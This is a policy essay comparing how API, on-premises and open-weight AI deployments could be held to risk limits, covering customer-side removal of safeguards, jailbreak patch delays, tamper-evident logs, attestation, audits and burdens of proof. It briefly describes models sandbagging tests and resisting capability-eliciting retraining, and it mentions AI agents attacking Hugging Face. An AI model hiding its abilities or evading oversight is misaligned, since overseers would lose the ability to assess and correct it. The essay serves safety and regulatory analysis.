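An on-premises customer may be able to change the model as well as run it. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* says the software Cohere supplies includes retraining tools, and Cohere's *Private deployments* promises that retrained models stay with the customer. A customer could therefore weaken a model's refusals without Cohere knowing.

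Some suppliers may not know how much their customers use a model. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises Google's Gemini on Dell hardware under a flat licence "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". This promise is about billing and may not rule out all record-keeping. By contrast, a supplier that charges by use would at least notice if a customer suddenly sent ten times as many requests.

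A developer can't reuse the API safety case unchanged for a model that runs on a customer's premises. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer can ban users, update the safeguards every day and restrict access within a month. They also assume that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. An administrator at the customer's site may well be able to remove them.

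The supplier knows who its customers are and has a contract with each of them. Cohere considers it unlikely that anyone would use its models to write malware in a business setting, because companies usually control what their staff do with internal systems. It rates the severity of such misuse as high to very high, and says that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile.

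The argument is reasonable, and it is why the first section's hypothetical case assumed only 50 potential misusers on-premises, compared with 1,000 for the API. But Cohere presents its ratings as illustrative and doesn't support them with counts of actual misuse. A regulator would need evidence of how many people can use each installation and how the customer controls them.

### What a supplier can use instead

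Customer vetting can show who is buying the model and what they say they want it for. Early users of on-premises Gemini included government agencies in Singapore and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media. Such customers are easy to identify and have a lot to lose from a scandal. But vetting an organisation doesn't show what each employee will do, and the information it gave may be out of date a year later. The supplier could require the customer to check staff before giving them access and to report how many people have access.

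A supplier can include filters with the model, and a red team can attack the complete package before it ships. This test shows how well the filters work when they are on, but not whether the customer leaves them on. Cohere, for example, lets customers choose between settings, including a "strict" one that prohibits profanity, explicit content and violence, and a "contextual" one that allows more. The supplier should therefore test the weakest setting a customer can select, as well as a version that the customer has retrained.

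If the customer keeps logs, an investigator can use them after an incident to find out who asked for what. Regular reviewers can also use them to check whether the customer's own monitoring works. However, the person misusing the model may also control the logs. Software can make changes to the logs easier to detect by linking each entry to the one before it, so that deleting a line leaves a visible break. This doesn't help if someone runs the model with logging turned off from the start.

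Encrypted weights and attested hardware can deal with part of that problem. Google already uses both to protect Gemini's weights, and each installation is a single Google-certified machine, according to Google Cloud's *How it works*. A supplier could include the filters and the logging system in the approved software that remote attestation checks for, and release the decryption key only to machines that pass. An administrator who removed a filter would then lose access to the model.

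Attestation proves that a particular program is running, but not that the program catches misuse. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while the processor is using it, can also make misuse harder for the supplier to see. NVIDIA promotes it as a way to keep Gemini customers' prompts and retraining data hidden. Google Cloud describes a related tool that assures customers that an authorised program is handling their data. For a safety case, the supplier needs assurance about the customer's machine. The same technology could provide this if the supplier received the results.

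On an air-gapped machine, the supplier can't check those results over a network. The machine could save them for an inspector to collect, or the hardware could block unapproved software from starting. The supplier would then have to prove that the customer couldn't bypass the hardware, which is harder when the customer has physical possession of it and plenty of time.

Audit rights let someone outside the customer's organisation check the installation, though a contract that grants them proves very little if nobody uses them. An auditor could compare the software with the approved version, interview staff and read the logs. The most useful test might be to send harmless imitations of dangerous requests through the system without warning the security team, then see whether the filters block them and whether anyone responds. An audit shows how the system worked on the day, so unannounced visits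 would be better evidence than scheduled ones.

On-premises developers can't repair a deployed model as quickly as API developers can, but requiring updates can partly make up for this. According to Google Cloud, customers install Google's air-gapped system by downloading the software on a connected computer, carrying it to the isolated site on a portable drive and checking that the files haven't changed. A supplier could deliver safety updates the same way. The check would show that the right files arrived, but the supplier would also need proof that the customer installed them.

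The main difficulty is fixing jailbreaks on customers' systems quickly enough. If a supplier takes ten days to fix a new jailbreak and its slowest customer installs updates every 90 days, the jailbreak could keep working there for 100 days. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the simulated risk exceeded the limit after about three months. The supplier could require monthly updates or issue licence keys that expire unless the customer installs the updates. Expiring keys would be easy to verify, but a late update could cut off a service that a hospital relied on.

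### The evidence that is still missing

Public material from Cohere and Google describes many of these controls but doesn't appear to include tests of how much misuse they prevent. Cohere says independent testers try to break into its model containers before major releases. These tests provide useful evidence about security flaws, but they don't measure how often a customer's employees could get dangerous help from the model.

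A supplier could avoid the problem by showing that its model is too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards. Under Cohere's 2025 framework, by contrast, a model is ready for release if evaluations find no significant regressions from earlier versions. This test protects customers against a sudden decline in safety or performance, but its baseline changes with each release and it sets no limit on harm. Cohere chose not to set thresholds for catastrophic risks, arguing that research into them was still immature. An outcome-based standard for biological weapons would require Cohere to produce a new kind of evidence.

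If the model is dangerous, the supplier should assume that safeguards it can't verify will fail. The hypothetical case in the first section makes this assumption for its 50 potential misusers, so its low figure of one extra attack a year depends on keeping the weights away from everyone else.

Suppose the supplier has 30 customers and each independently has a 1% chance a year of leaking the weights. The chance that at least one copy leaks during the year is then 26%. If a leak at the start of the year let all 1,000 potential attackers use the model, the expected number of extra attacks would rise from one to about six. With a 0.1% chance per customer, it would rise to about 1.6.

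For a supplier with many customers, the security of the weights may therefore matter more than the quality of the bundled filters. An independent team could test this security by trying to extract the weights from an installed machine, with the same physical access as a customer. The supplier could then report whether the team succeeded and how much time and money it spent.

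## Can the remaining risk of different deployments be measured on one scale?

A regulator could put API, on-premises and open-weight models on one scale by estimating how many extra incidents each would cause in a year. The arithmetic is simple and shows what each developer would have to achieve. But most of the inputs are guesses, so for now such an estimate can inform a release decision but shouldn't settle it.

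### One limit applied to three deployments

The simplest version multiplies three numbers:

Added incidents a year = people who try × share who get usable access × added chance of success

People have usable access if they can get the model's help despite its safeguards. Uplift is how much that help increases their chance of success.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people a year would attempt a certain attack, and the regulator allows a model to add 0.01 incidents a year, or one a century on average. An API developer's safeguards stop all but 2% of these people from getting the model's help, and the model raises the chance of success for that 2% by 0.5 percentage points. The model adds an expected 100 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.01 incidents a year, so it just passes.

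If the developer published the same weights, all 100 people would have access and the model would add 0.5 incidents a year. To meet the limit, an open-weight model could add no more than 0.01 percentage points to each person's chance of success, one-fiftieth of what the API model adds.

For the on-premises model, the only risk considered here is that the weights leak from a customer's site. If there is a 2% chance of a leak at the start of the year, and a leak would give all 100 people access, the expected number is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

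| Deployment | Usable access | Added chance of success | Added incidents in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 2% of people | 0.5 points | 0.01 |
| Open-weight, same model | Everyone | 0.5 points | 0.5 |
| Open-weight, less dangerous model | Everyone | 0.01 points | 0.01 |
| On-premises, leaks only | 2% chance that everyone gets it | 0.5 points | 0.01 |

The API figure leaves out theft, and a developer exactly at the limit has no room for it.

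The comparison between deployments is more reliable than the result for any one of them. If 300 people tried instead of 100, every figure in the last column would triple and all four deployments would fail, but publishing the weights would still cause fifty times as many incidents as offering the model through the API. A regulator could therefore judge whether an open-weight model was as safe as a particular API model without knowing the number of attackers, as long as the same people would try to use both. This is a good reason to compare models with a reference deployment, much as aviation regulators compare new designs with established ones. The regulator would still have to decide whether the reference was safe enough.

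### Why the standard has to specify a period

The on-premises model passes in its first year, but if a leak is permanent, the chance that the weights are in circulation rises every year. By the fifth year it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The expected number of added incidents in that year is 0.5 × 0.096, or about 0.048, nearly five times the limit.

Over five years, the on-premises model would cause about 0.146 expected incidents, compared with 0.05 for an API model that stayed exactly at the limit. A regulator who looked only at the first year would call the two deployments equivalent, although the on-premises total is almost three times as high. To bring that total down to 0.05, the supplier would have to cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to about 0.67%. If the rule applied the limit of 0.01 to each year separately, the supplier would have to cut the chance to about 0.4%.

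Open-weight models can become riskier over time for a different reason, which is that retraining methods can improve. If better methods doubled the added chance of success every year, a model that met the limit at release would add 0.16 incidents in its fifth year. The risk could also fall, for example if society's defences improved. A standard has to state how many years developers must consider and whether they may count on improvements that others would have to make.

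*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that a period of 12 months may suit AI companies because it matches their business cycle. It also points out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a 12-month limit could miss the harm. Other industries set limits in units that suit their technology, such as flight-hours in aviation and reactor-years in nuclear power. An hour of use would be a poor unit for AI, since nobody knows how many hours people spend running an open-weight model.

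### Why the inputs are so uncertain

Nobody can check a limit of 0.01 incidents a year by waiting for incidents. A developer would need about 300 years without an incident to show with 95% confidence that its model was below the limit, because a model that caused incidents at exactly that rate would still have a 5% chance of causing none in that time.

Experiments are faster, but they still need many participants. If about 600 people attempted the task with the model's help and none succeeded, a developer could conclude with the same confidence that the model adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Showing that a model meets the open-weight limit of 0.01 points would take about 30,000 people, again with no successes. In a study of 1,000, a single success due to the model would suggest an uplift of 0.1 points, ten times the limit. Researchers also can't ethically run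 the experiment with a real weapon, so they have to use harmless substitutes and judge how well these represent an attack.

Researchers can instead build the estimate from smaller pieces. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a method that divides an attack into steps, estimates how each would go without AI, and uses test scores to judge how much a model changes it. Researchers have applied this method to nine models of cyber risk. For biological weapons, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests asking different assessors about different stages, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no single assessor can easily steer the combined estimate towards the answer a company wants. But errors at each stage multiply, so if assessors put the chance of success at each of five stages at half its true value, the combined estimate will be 32 times too low.

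Companies know what their models can do, and some know how people use them, but governments hold the intelligence on who might want to carry out an attack. A developer therefore can't reliably estimate the number of potential attackers by itself. A regulator could publish one figure for every developer to use. The figure might be wrong, but it would prevent two developers from reaching different results for the same model by assuming different numbers of attackers.

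The formula also treats all attackers as identical, which can make an API model look safer than it is. Suppose 10 of the 100 people are skilled, and the model adds 2 percentage points to their chance of success but a third of a point for the other 90. The average is still 0.5 points. But if the two people who get past the API's safeguards are both skilled, the model adds 0.04 incidents a year, four times the limit. The average is accurate for the open-weight model because everyone has access.

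How much misuse a developer sees after release depends on how the model is deployed. If an API model and an open-weight model each contributed to ten incidents, the API developer might find eight of them in its logs while the open-weight developer heard about one. A regulator comparing their reports would conclude that the API model was eight times as harmful. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and don't work well together. It also discusses ways to embed an identifiable pattern in a model's outputs, which could help investigators trace an incident to an open-weight model if the pattern survived retraining.

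Tests before release can underestimate what a model can do. Testers may give it less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have. A capable model might also hide its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that advanced models may be able to resist even the retraining that testers use to bring out hidden abilities. If a test missed a dangerous ability, the risk estimates for all three deployments would be too low, but only the API developer could be sure of correcting the mistake for every user.

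### Why regulators fall back on capabilities and practices

Because of these problems, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends a compromise. A company should first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to help set capability thresholds, the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. It should base most of its decisions on these thresholds, because it can test a model's abilities much more reliably than it can estimate the resulting harm. If the estimated risk exceeds the limit, the release needn't be blocked automatically. The company could instead be required to run more tests or notify the regulator, which might have the power to veto the release.

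A capability threshold on its own leaves out how many people would misuse the model, how many the safeguards would stop and how well society could defend itself. Calculating the threshold backwards from the risk limit accounts for all three. In the example above, this gives thresholds of 0.5 percentage points for the API and 0.01 for open weights. Someone still has to work out which test scores correspond to those figures.

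Separate capability thresholds can also be stricter for one danger than another without anyone intending it. A company might stop a release over a small risk of a biological attack while accepting a much larger risk of equally deadly cyberattacks. Risk limits can use the same unit for both, such as expected deaths, and can cover several dangers together. The US space industry once had limits for debris, toxic gas and blast during a launch, each 30 in a million, and replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Under a combined limit for AI, an open-weight developer that had removed nearly all the biological risk could accept somewhat more cyber risk.

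Required practices are even easier to enforce, but they leave the remaining risk unknown and may prevent developers from using better ones.

Regulators can't simply copy a risk limit from another industry. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a review of the limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable annual chance ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators are also stricter about large accidents than small ones. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The formula in the example counts incidents regardless of size, so it would need another term to apply a rule like this.

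Many industries set two limits on risk instead of one. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An API developer in the middle range could keep adding filters after release, but an open-weight developer would have to make nearly all its improvements before publishing the weights.

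### How wide the safety margin should be

One way to deal with uncertainty is to set the limit below the level that would be intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends a wider margin for open weights, because the developer can't monitor or withdraw them. For example, if the danger point is a model with a human expert's knowledge of weapons, the threshold for an open-weight model might be halfway to that level. It's hard to say what "halfway" means on a test, because a model that scores half as well as an expert doesn't necessarily give an attacker half as much help.

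The report also recommends that some thresholds ignore safeguards, because people could easily bypass or remove almost all the safeguards available when it came out in February 2025. That rule still makes sense for refusals in open-weight models, but it now looks too strict for API models, given how rarely outside testers got past the filters on Claude Fable 5.1. In the worked example, it would raise the API model's incidents from 0.01 to 0.5 and give the developer no credit for safeguards that stop 98% of attackers.

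A margin shouldn't be so wide that any measurable uplift counts as intolerable, because developers would then have a reason to run small, insensitive studies that detect nothing. The report suggests treating a small but detectable increase as a reason for further tests. It also describes comparing the top of the estimated range with the threshold, and running a larger study if the range overlaps the threshold. This gives developers a reason to measure carefully, because a larger study usually gives a narrower range.

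### Companies don't yet state comparable limits

If each company published its own risk limit as a probability and an amount of harm, outsiders could at least compare them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no company that did. It scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based largely on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On the criteria covering risk limits and how companies apply them, the median was 17% and OpenAI scored highest, at 28%.

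Some companies, including OpenAI and xAI, specify a size of harm but not the probability of it they would accept, and a comparison needs both. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI uses more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion. OpenAI's definition requires a much larger disaster, but its limit could still be stricter if it accepted a much smaller chance of one.

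The companies also set no measurable target for how well their safeguards against misuse must work, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. In the worked example, a regulator would use that rate to determine whether 2% or 20% of attackers had usable access. Companies are more precise about security. Google DeepMind, for instance, links dangerous capabilities to security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, and other companies could use the same scale.

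Cohere came last overall but scored highest on one relevant criterion, whether a company prioritises the most likely and most severe risks. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high. A regulator would need numbers for these ratings to compare the risk of Cohere's on-premises models with that of an API.

The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. Another team might have scored some passages differently, and the study's publisher, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third. The frameworks also change, and Meta has replaced its own since the study. Still, the study suggests that companies could do much better without inventing anything new. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

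### What an auditor can check

A regulator also needs to know whether the developer's evidence is accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and can be more confident in the findings, whether or not they are favourable.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
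|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off, plus limited internal information | Abilities that only skilled testing brings out, or practices that differ from written policy | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training data, internal records and staff | Problems in areas they didn't sample, or hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
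| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of highly capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels infeasible but thought enough investment might make them possible in 2027. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from more auditing, but the paper openly describes what each level would fail to detect.

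The three deployments need different audits. For an API model, the main danger is that the audit's findings go out of date. A company can change a filter or give the model a new tool without changing the weights, and either change can alter the risk. At level 2, auditors check that the model they tested is the one that customers are using. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

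An audit of an on-premises supplier could examine the wrong system. The paper warns that auditors may approve a company's best-known product and miss riskier ones, such as custom weights that the company has moved to a customer's data centre. To verify the 2% chance of a leak in the worked example, auditors would need to visit a sample of customers, because inspecting the supplier's own offices would reveal little about that risk.

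An open-weight model doesn't change after publication, so a finding about the original weights stays accurate for longer. Anyone can also repeat the tests, which makes it harder for the developer to hide a bad result. But outsiders can run them only once it's too late to stop the release, so the audit has to happen before release and include retraining the model. If the developer relies on having filtered its training data, a level 1 audit would be a weak check, because the auditors would have to accept the developer's account of how it trained the model. A level 2 audit would let them look at part of the data.

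Even a level 4 audit couldn't confirm that a model adds fewer than 0.01 incidents a year. Auditors can check how often testers got past a filter or how a company stores its weights, but they have no better way than anyone else to find out how many people want to carry out an attack.

Auditors also need to be independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research on early audits described as external, even though the developer chose the auditor, paid for the work and could sometimes stop publication. None of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work.

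### Three forms of proof

A regulator could ask for a numerical estimate, a safety case or compliance with a list of accepted practices. These forms of proof differ in who judges them and how they handle uncertainty.

| Form of proof | What the developer must show | Who judges | What happens if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | The estimated risk, including its margin of error, is below the limit | The regulator | The developer reduces the risk or collects more evidence |
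| Safety case | A structured argument and its evidence establish that the risk is acceptable | An independent reviewer, who reports to the regulator | The reviewer rejects the case or attaches conditions |
| Accepted practices, with alternatives | The developer follows the list, or its alternative works at least as well | An inspector for listed practices, technical experts for alternatives | A listed practice still passes, but an alternative fails |

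A numerical limit is the only one of these that puts every deployment on the same scale. It also makes it harder for a company to see the results and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But the company still has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that regulators may need to make their own estimates. A small agency could do this for at most a few models a year.

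A safety case can include evidence that doesn't reduce to one number. An open-weight developer might show that an attempt to retrain its model for biology failed and prove what it removed from the data, while an on-premises supplier might rely on locked hardware and customer inspections. The reviewer can examine each weak point in the argument. But reviewers may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so a developer's result could depend on which reviewer it chose, much as New Zealand's builders could go to a private certifier instead of the local council. This would be less of a problem if the regulator set the risk limit and assigned the reviewers.

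A list of accepted practices is the easiest to check and the most predictable for companies, but it treats uncertainty unevenly. Suppose nobody knows how well user monitoring prevents attacks. An API developer that monitors its users still passes, while an open-weight developer that filters its training data instead has to prove that filtering works as well as monitoring, which is impossible. The regulator would need to publish an estimate of what each listed practice achieves before it could fairly judge an alternative.

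For now, a safety case judged against a published limit seems the most workable of these options for highly capable models. The limit gives reviewers a common target, and they can reject an estimate that rests on a doubtful assumption even if the final number is low enough. A list could still be enough for models that are clearly too weak to pose a risk near the limit.

### Who bears the burden of proof

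The burden of proof can matter more than the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.01 added incidents a year, and the best estimate for an open-weight model is 0.005, with a plausible range from 0.0005 to 0.05. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, the release would be blocked, because the top of the range is five times the limit. If the regulator has to prove that the model is dangerous, the release would be allowed, because the bottom of the range is far below the limit.

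*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* would require developers to present a safety case while governments built up the expertise to examine it. That is reasonable, since the developer knows the most about its model and chooses whether to release it, but it shouldn't also set the risk threshold. The paper cites a 2024 survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set these thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that regulators have more legitimacy than developers to set them, because the public would suffer most of the harm.

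The developer can't carry the whole burden of proof, however, because it has no access to intelligence about attackers. The government should provide that part of the estimate, or at least a range. The amount of proof required could also depend on the consequences of a wrong decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends a larger margin when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. A regulator could accept weaker evidence for an API model on condition that the developer keeps testing and can shut the model down within a day, but it couldn't attach that condition to published weights.

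On-premises suppliers are difficult to assess because their customers may hold the missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A military customer with an isolated network may have a good reason to keep inspectors out, but the regulator still wouldn't know whether the filters were on. It should therefore calculate the risk as if they were off and let the supplier offset the added risk with security it can demonstrate.

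## Would one risk target be fair to open-weight developers?

A single limit on risk would restrict open-weight developers more than their competitors. In the previous section's invented example, every developer was allowed to add 0.01 attacks a year, but an open-weight model could give each attacker only one-fiftieth as much help as a model behind an API. Disagreement about whether this is fair is partly about facts, such as whether open models help defenders more than attackers, and partly about values, such as how much danger the public should accept in exchange for cheaper and more widely available AI. Research could settle the question about defenders but not how much danger is worth accepting.

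### The same limit for everyone

MacCarthy argues that companies should have to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish its weights. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly called for mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

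One argument for equal treatment is that victims suffer just as much whether the attacker downloaded a model or opened an account to use one. A looser limit for open weights would also penalise companies that pay for safeguards. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and one spends $20 million a year on filters, identity checks and monitoring. If the looser limit let the other avoid that cost by publishing its weights, the law would reward the riskier choice.

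Applying the same tests to every model doesn't guarantee the same limit on harm, because models with the same test score can cause very different amounts of harm depending on whether they are offered through an API or released as open weights. Amodei calls for the tests but doesn't specify the limit.

Critics also doubt that a government could enforce a ban on weights that fail the tests, because copies spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people would still need a site such as Hugging Face to download the weights or a cloud company to run them, and that US law can apply to both. He compares the ban to gun control, which he says improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

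Better hardware weakens this reply. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two desktop computers, so anyone who has the files and the machines can run it without a cloud company. A regulator would therefore have to enforce an equal limit mainly before publication, and only on developers it can reach. MacCarthy and Amodei both conclude that China would have to cooperate. MacCarthy thinks the United States could encourage this by making compliance a condition of access to the US market.

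By contrast, the US administration told leading AI companies on 4 August that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026).

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if the government held back open ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks warn of "regulatory capture", in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine but that cheaper open models also threaten their business.

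Supporters of open weights have commercial interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that the chipmaker Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. These interests are a good reason to let someone other than the companies set the limit, but they don't show which companies are right about the risk.

### When an equal limit becomes a ban

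A limit that applies to everyone can still amount to a ban on open-weight models if only closed developers can meet it. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes a version of this argument about licensing, export controls and uncertain liability rules. It argues that closed developers can comply more easily because they control how people use their models, while open-weight developers could reach a "regulatory cliff" beyond which they have no clear way to comply.

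Whether an equal limit would have this effect depends on how dangerous the model is. The table assumes, as in the previous section, that 100 people a year attempt an attack, that the API's safeguards stop 98 of them, and that the limit is 0.01 added attacks.

| Added chance of success for an attacker with full access | Behind an API | As open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.01 percentage points | Passes | Passes |
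| Between 0.01 and 0.5 points | Passes | Fails |
| Above 0.5 points | Fails unless the safeguards improve | Fails |

Only between 0.01 and 0.5 points does an open-weight model fail the limit while an API model passes. If the API's safeguards stopped only half of the attackers, the API model would fail above 0.02 points, and the two kinds of developer would face almost the same restriction. Open-weight developers are at a disadvantage in this example because the API's safeguards are effective at reducing risk, not because of prejudice against openness.

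Real models fall on both sides of such a limit. A limit at OpenAI's "High" danger level would have allowed the release of gpt-oss, which the company judged to be below that level even after retraining. It is hard to see how the weights of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, could meet any limit that properly accounted for OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity.

Open models may soon reach that level. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills. If that gap applied to Astra, open models would match it between January and April 2027, though the institute warns against assuming that they will keep pace with the latest jumps. For hacking, an equal limit could therefore within months become a ban on open weights near the frontier. For biology, developers may be able to stay under the limit for longer by filtering their training data.

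Some companies already hold back their best models. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder model private. Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally doesn't release its most advanced technology openly, for security and performance reasons.

A fixed limit would be stricter than this voluntary delay. With a constant six-month delay, open models would keep improving half a year behind the frontier, but under a fixed limit they would have to stop gaining dangerous abilities. If developers couldn't separate those abilities from useful ones, open models would fall further behind with every new API model. This is the best argument that an equal limit would be unfair, but nobody has established whether developers can separate the two.

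Better safeguards would ease the problem. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and Anthropic points to its research with AE Studio on modular training as one promising approach. Until such methods work, an equal limit would burden open-weight developers and their users, while a looser one would leave more risk with the people an attack might harm.

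### Weighing risks against benefits

By 3 August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter in support of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Signatories include companies that publish weights, such as Meta and Mistral, and companies that mostly sell closed models, such as OpenAI and Google. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but also describe benefits that a risk limit would not count. Outsiders can examine the models for flaws, defenders can adapt them, and customers can keep control of their own data. Competition also makes it harder for a few companies to control the technology.

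AI Frontiers concludes that regulators must weigh proven risks against benefits when deciding which risks are unacceptable. This test differs from a risk limit because it can accept a model that exceeds the limit if its benefits are large enough, or reject one within the limit if its benefits are too small.

Suppose each attack would cost society $1 billion. An open-weight model that adds 0.5 attacks a year causes $500 million in expected harm. If it also brings $800 million in benefits, it passes the weighing test but exceeds a limit of 0.01 attacks a year. Another model that adds 0.005 attacks a year, or $5 million in expected harm, stays within the limit but fails the weighing test if it brings $2 million in benefits.

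The weighing test should count only the benefits that come from publishing the weights. Suppose the developer of the $800 million model could offer it through an API instead, with $700 million in benefits and 0.01 added attacks. Compared with the API, publishing the weights would add $100 million in benefits and $490 million in expected harm. The open release would therefore fail the test, even though it passes when the alternative is no model.

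The clearest example of a benefit of open weights comes from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, closed AI tools refused to help with the investigation because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers to analyse more than 17,000 actions.

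This shows that defenders sometimes need a capable model they control, but not that they need open weights at the frontier, since GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models in cyber tests. A vetted-access programme might also have helped, but only if Hugging Face had joined before the attack or could have got approval within hours.

The evidence on outside scrutiny comes largely from people who already favour openness. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of more than 45 specialists convened by Mozilla and Columbia University. They found that openness can make AI safer by letting independent researchers examine models and build their own safeguards. Researchers could do much of this work on models below a danger limit, but couldn't use them to study abilities that appear only at the frontier.

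Privacy is a weaker reason to publish weights, because customers can also keep their data on their own machines with an on-premises model. But they still depend on a supplier, and on a contract that a small organisation may not be able to afford.

Economic benefits are as hard to measure as rare attacks. AI Frontiers counts more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which shows how widely people experiment with open weights but not how much value they create. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models, so it relied on estimates for open science and open-source software. A regulator that weighed risks against benefits would therefore need uncertain estimates of both, while one that set a limit on risk would need only the risk estimate.

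There is also disagreement about whether broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. François and colleagues quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which described a general consensus that open security tools help defenders more. Anthropic disputes the open letter's claim that broad access to AI necessarily does the same. Amodei's main example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences could take years to deliver.

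Both views could be right, because a company can often fix a software flaw much faster than a government can vaccinate a population. A regulator could assess defensive benefits separately for each kind of harm, and might then give them more credit in cybersecurity than in biology.

The people who save money by using an open model aren't necessarily those who would die in an attack, and evidence can't settle how to weigh one person's savings against another's safety. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* ranks the damage restrictions could do to innovation and liberty above the current security risk. Someone who shares that priority could accept the same estimate of attacks as MacCarthy and still oppose a limit.

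A regulator could use both tests, much as UK nuclear regulators use two levels of risk. It could refuse any release whose risk exceeds an upper limit, whatever the benefits, and weigh risks against benefits for the rest. This would protect the public from the worst outcomes while giving open-weight developers credit, below the limit, for benefits that API models don't provide.

### Openness in tiers

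Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that release conditions should become stricter as models become more capable, and that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. They had already proposed tiers of release in *Beyond the Binary*.

They criticise the current system for letting each developer decide for itself. They call OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models a "moving target". They want common standards with clear thresholds, so that one company can't publish, with almost no testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

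*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, proposes letting leading AI companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute believes a model can be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish, but admits that the range of capability that meets both conditions may be narrow.

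Tiered release has more support than the public argument suggests. AI Frontiers opposes restrictions by default but would accept independent evaluation before release and a documented decision that accounts for the known risks. The remaining disagreement is about inconclusive evaluations. Özcan and colleagues would keep the weights private until the developer demonstrated safety, while AI Frontiers would allow publication unless there was convincing evidence of an unacceptable risk. More testing would reduce the number of unclear cases, but whether to risk releasing a dangerous model or withholding a safe one is a value judgment.

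Tiers also have practical weaknesses. Verified users could leak the weights, just as on-premises customers could, and the risk grows with every user who receives a copy. The people who benefit most from open weights, such as researchers without an institution, may be the least able to get verified.

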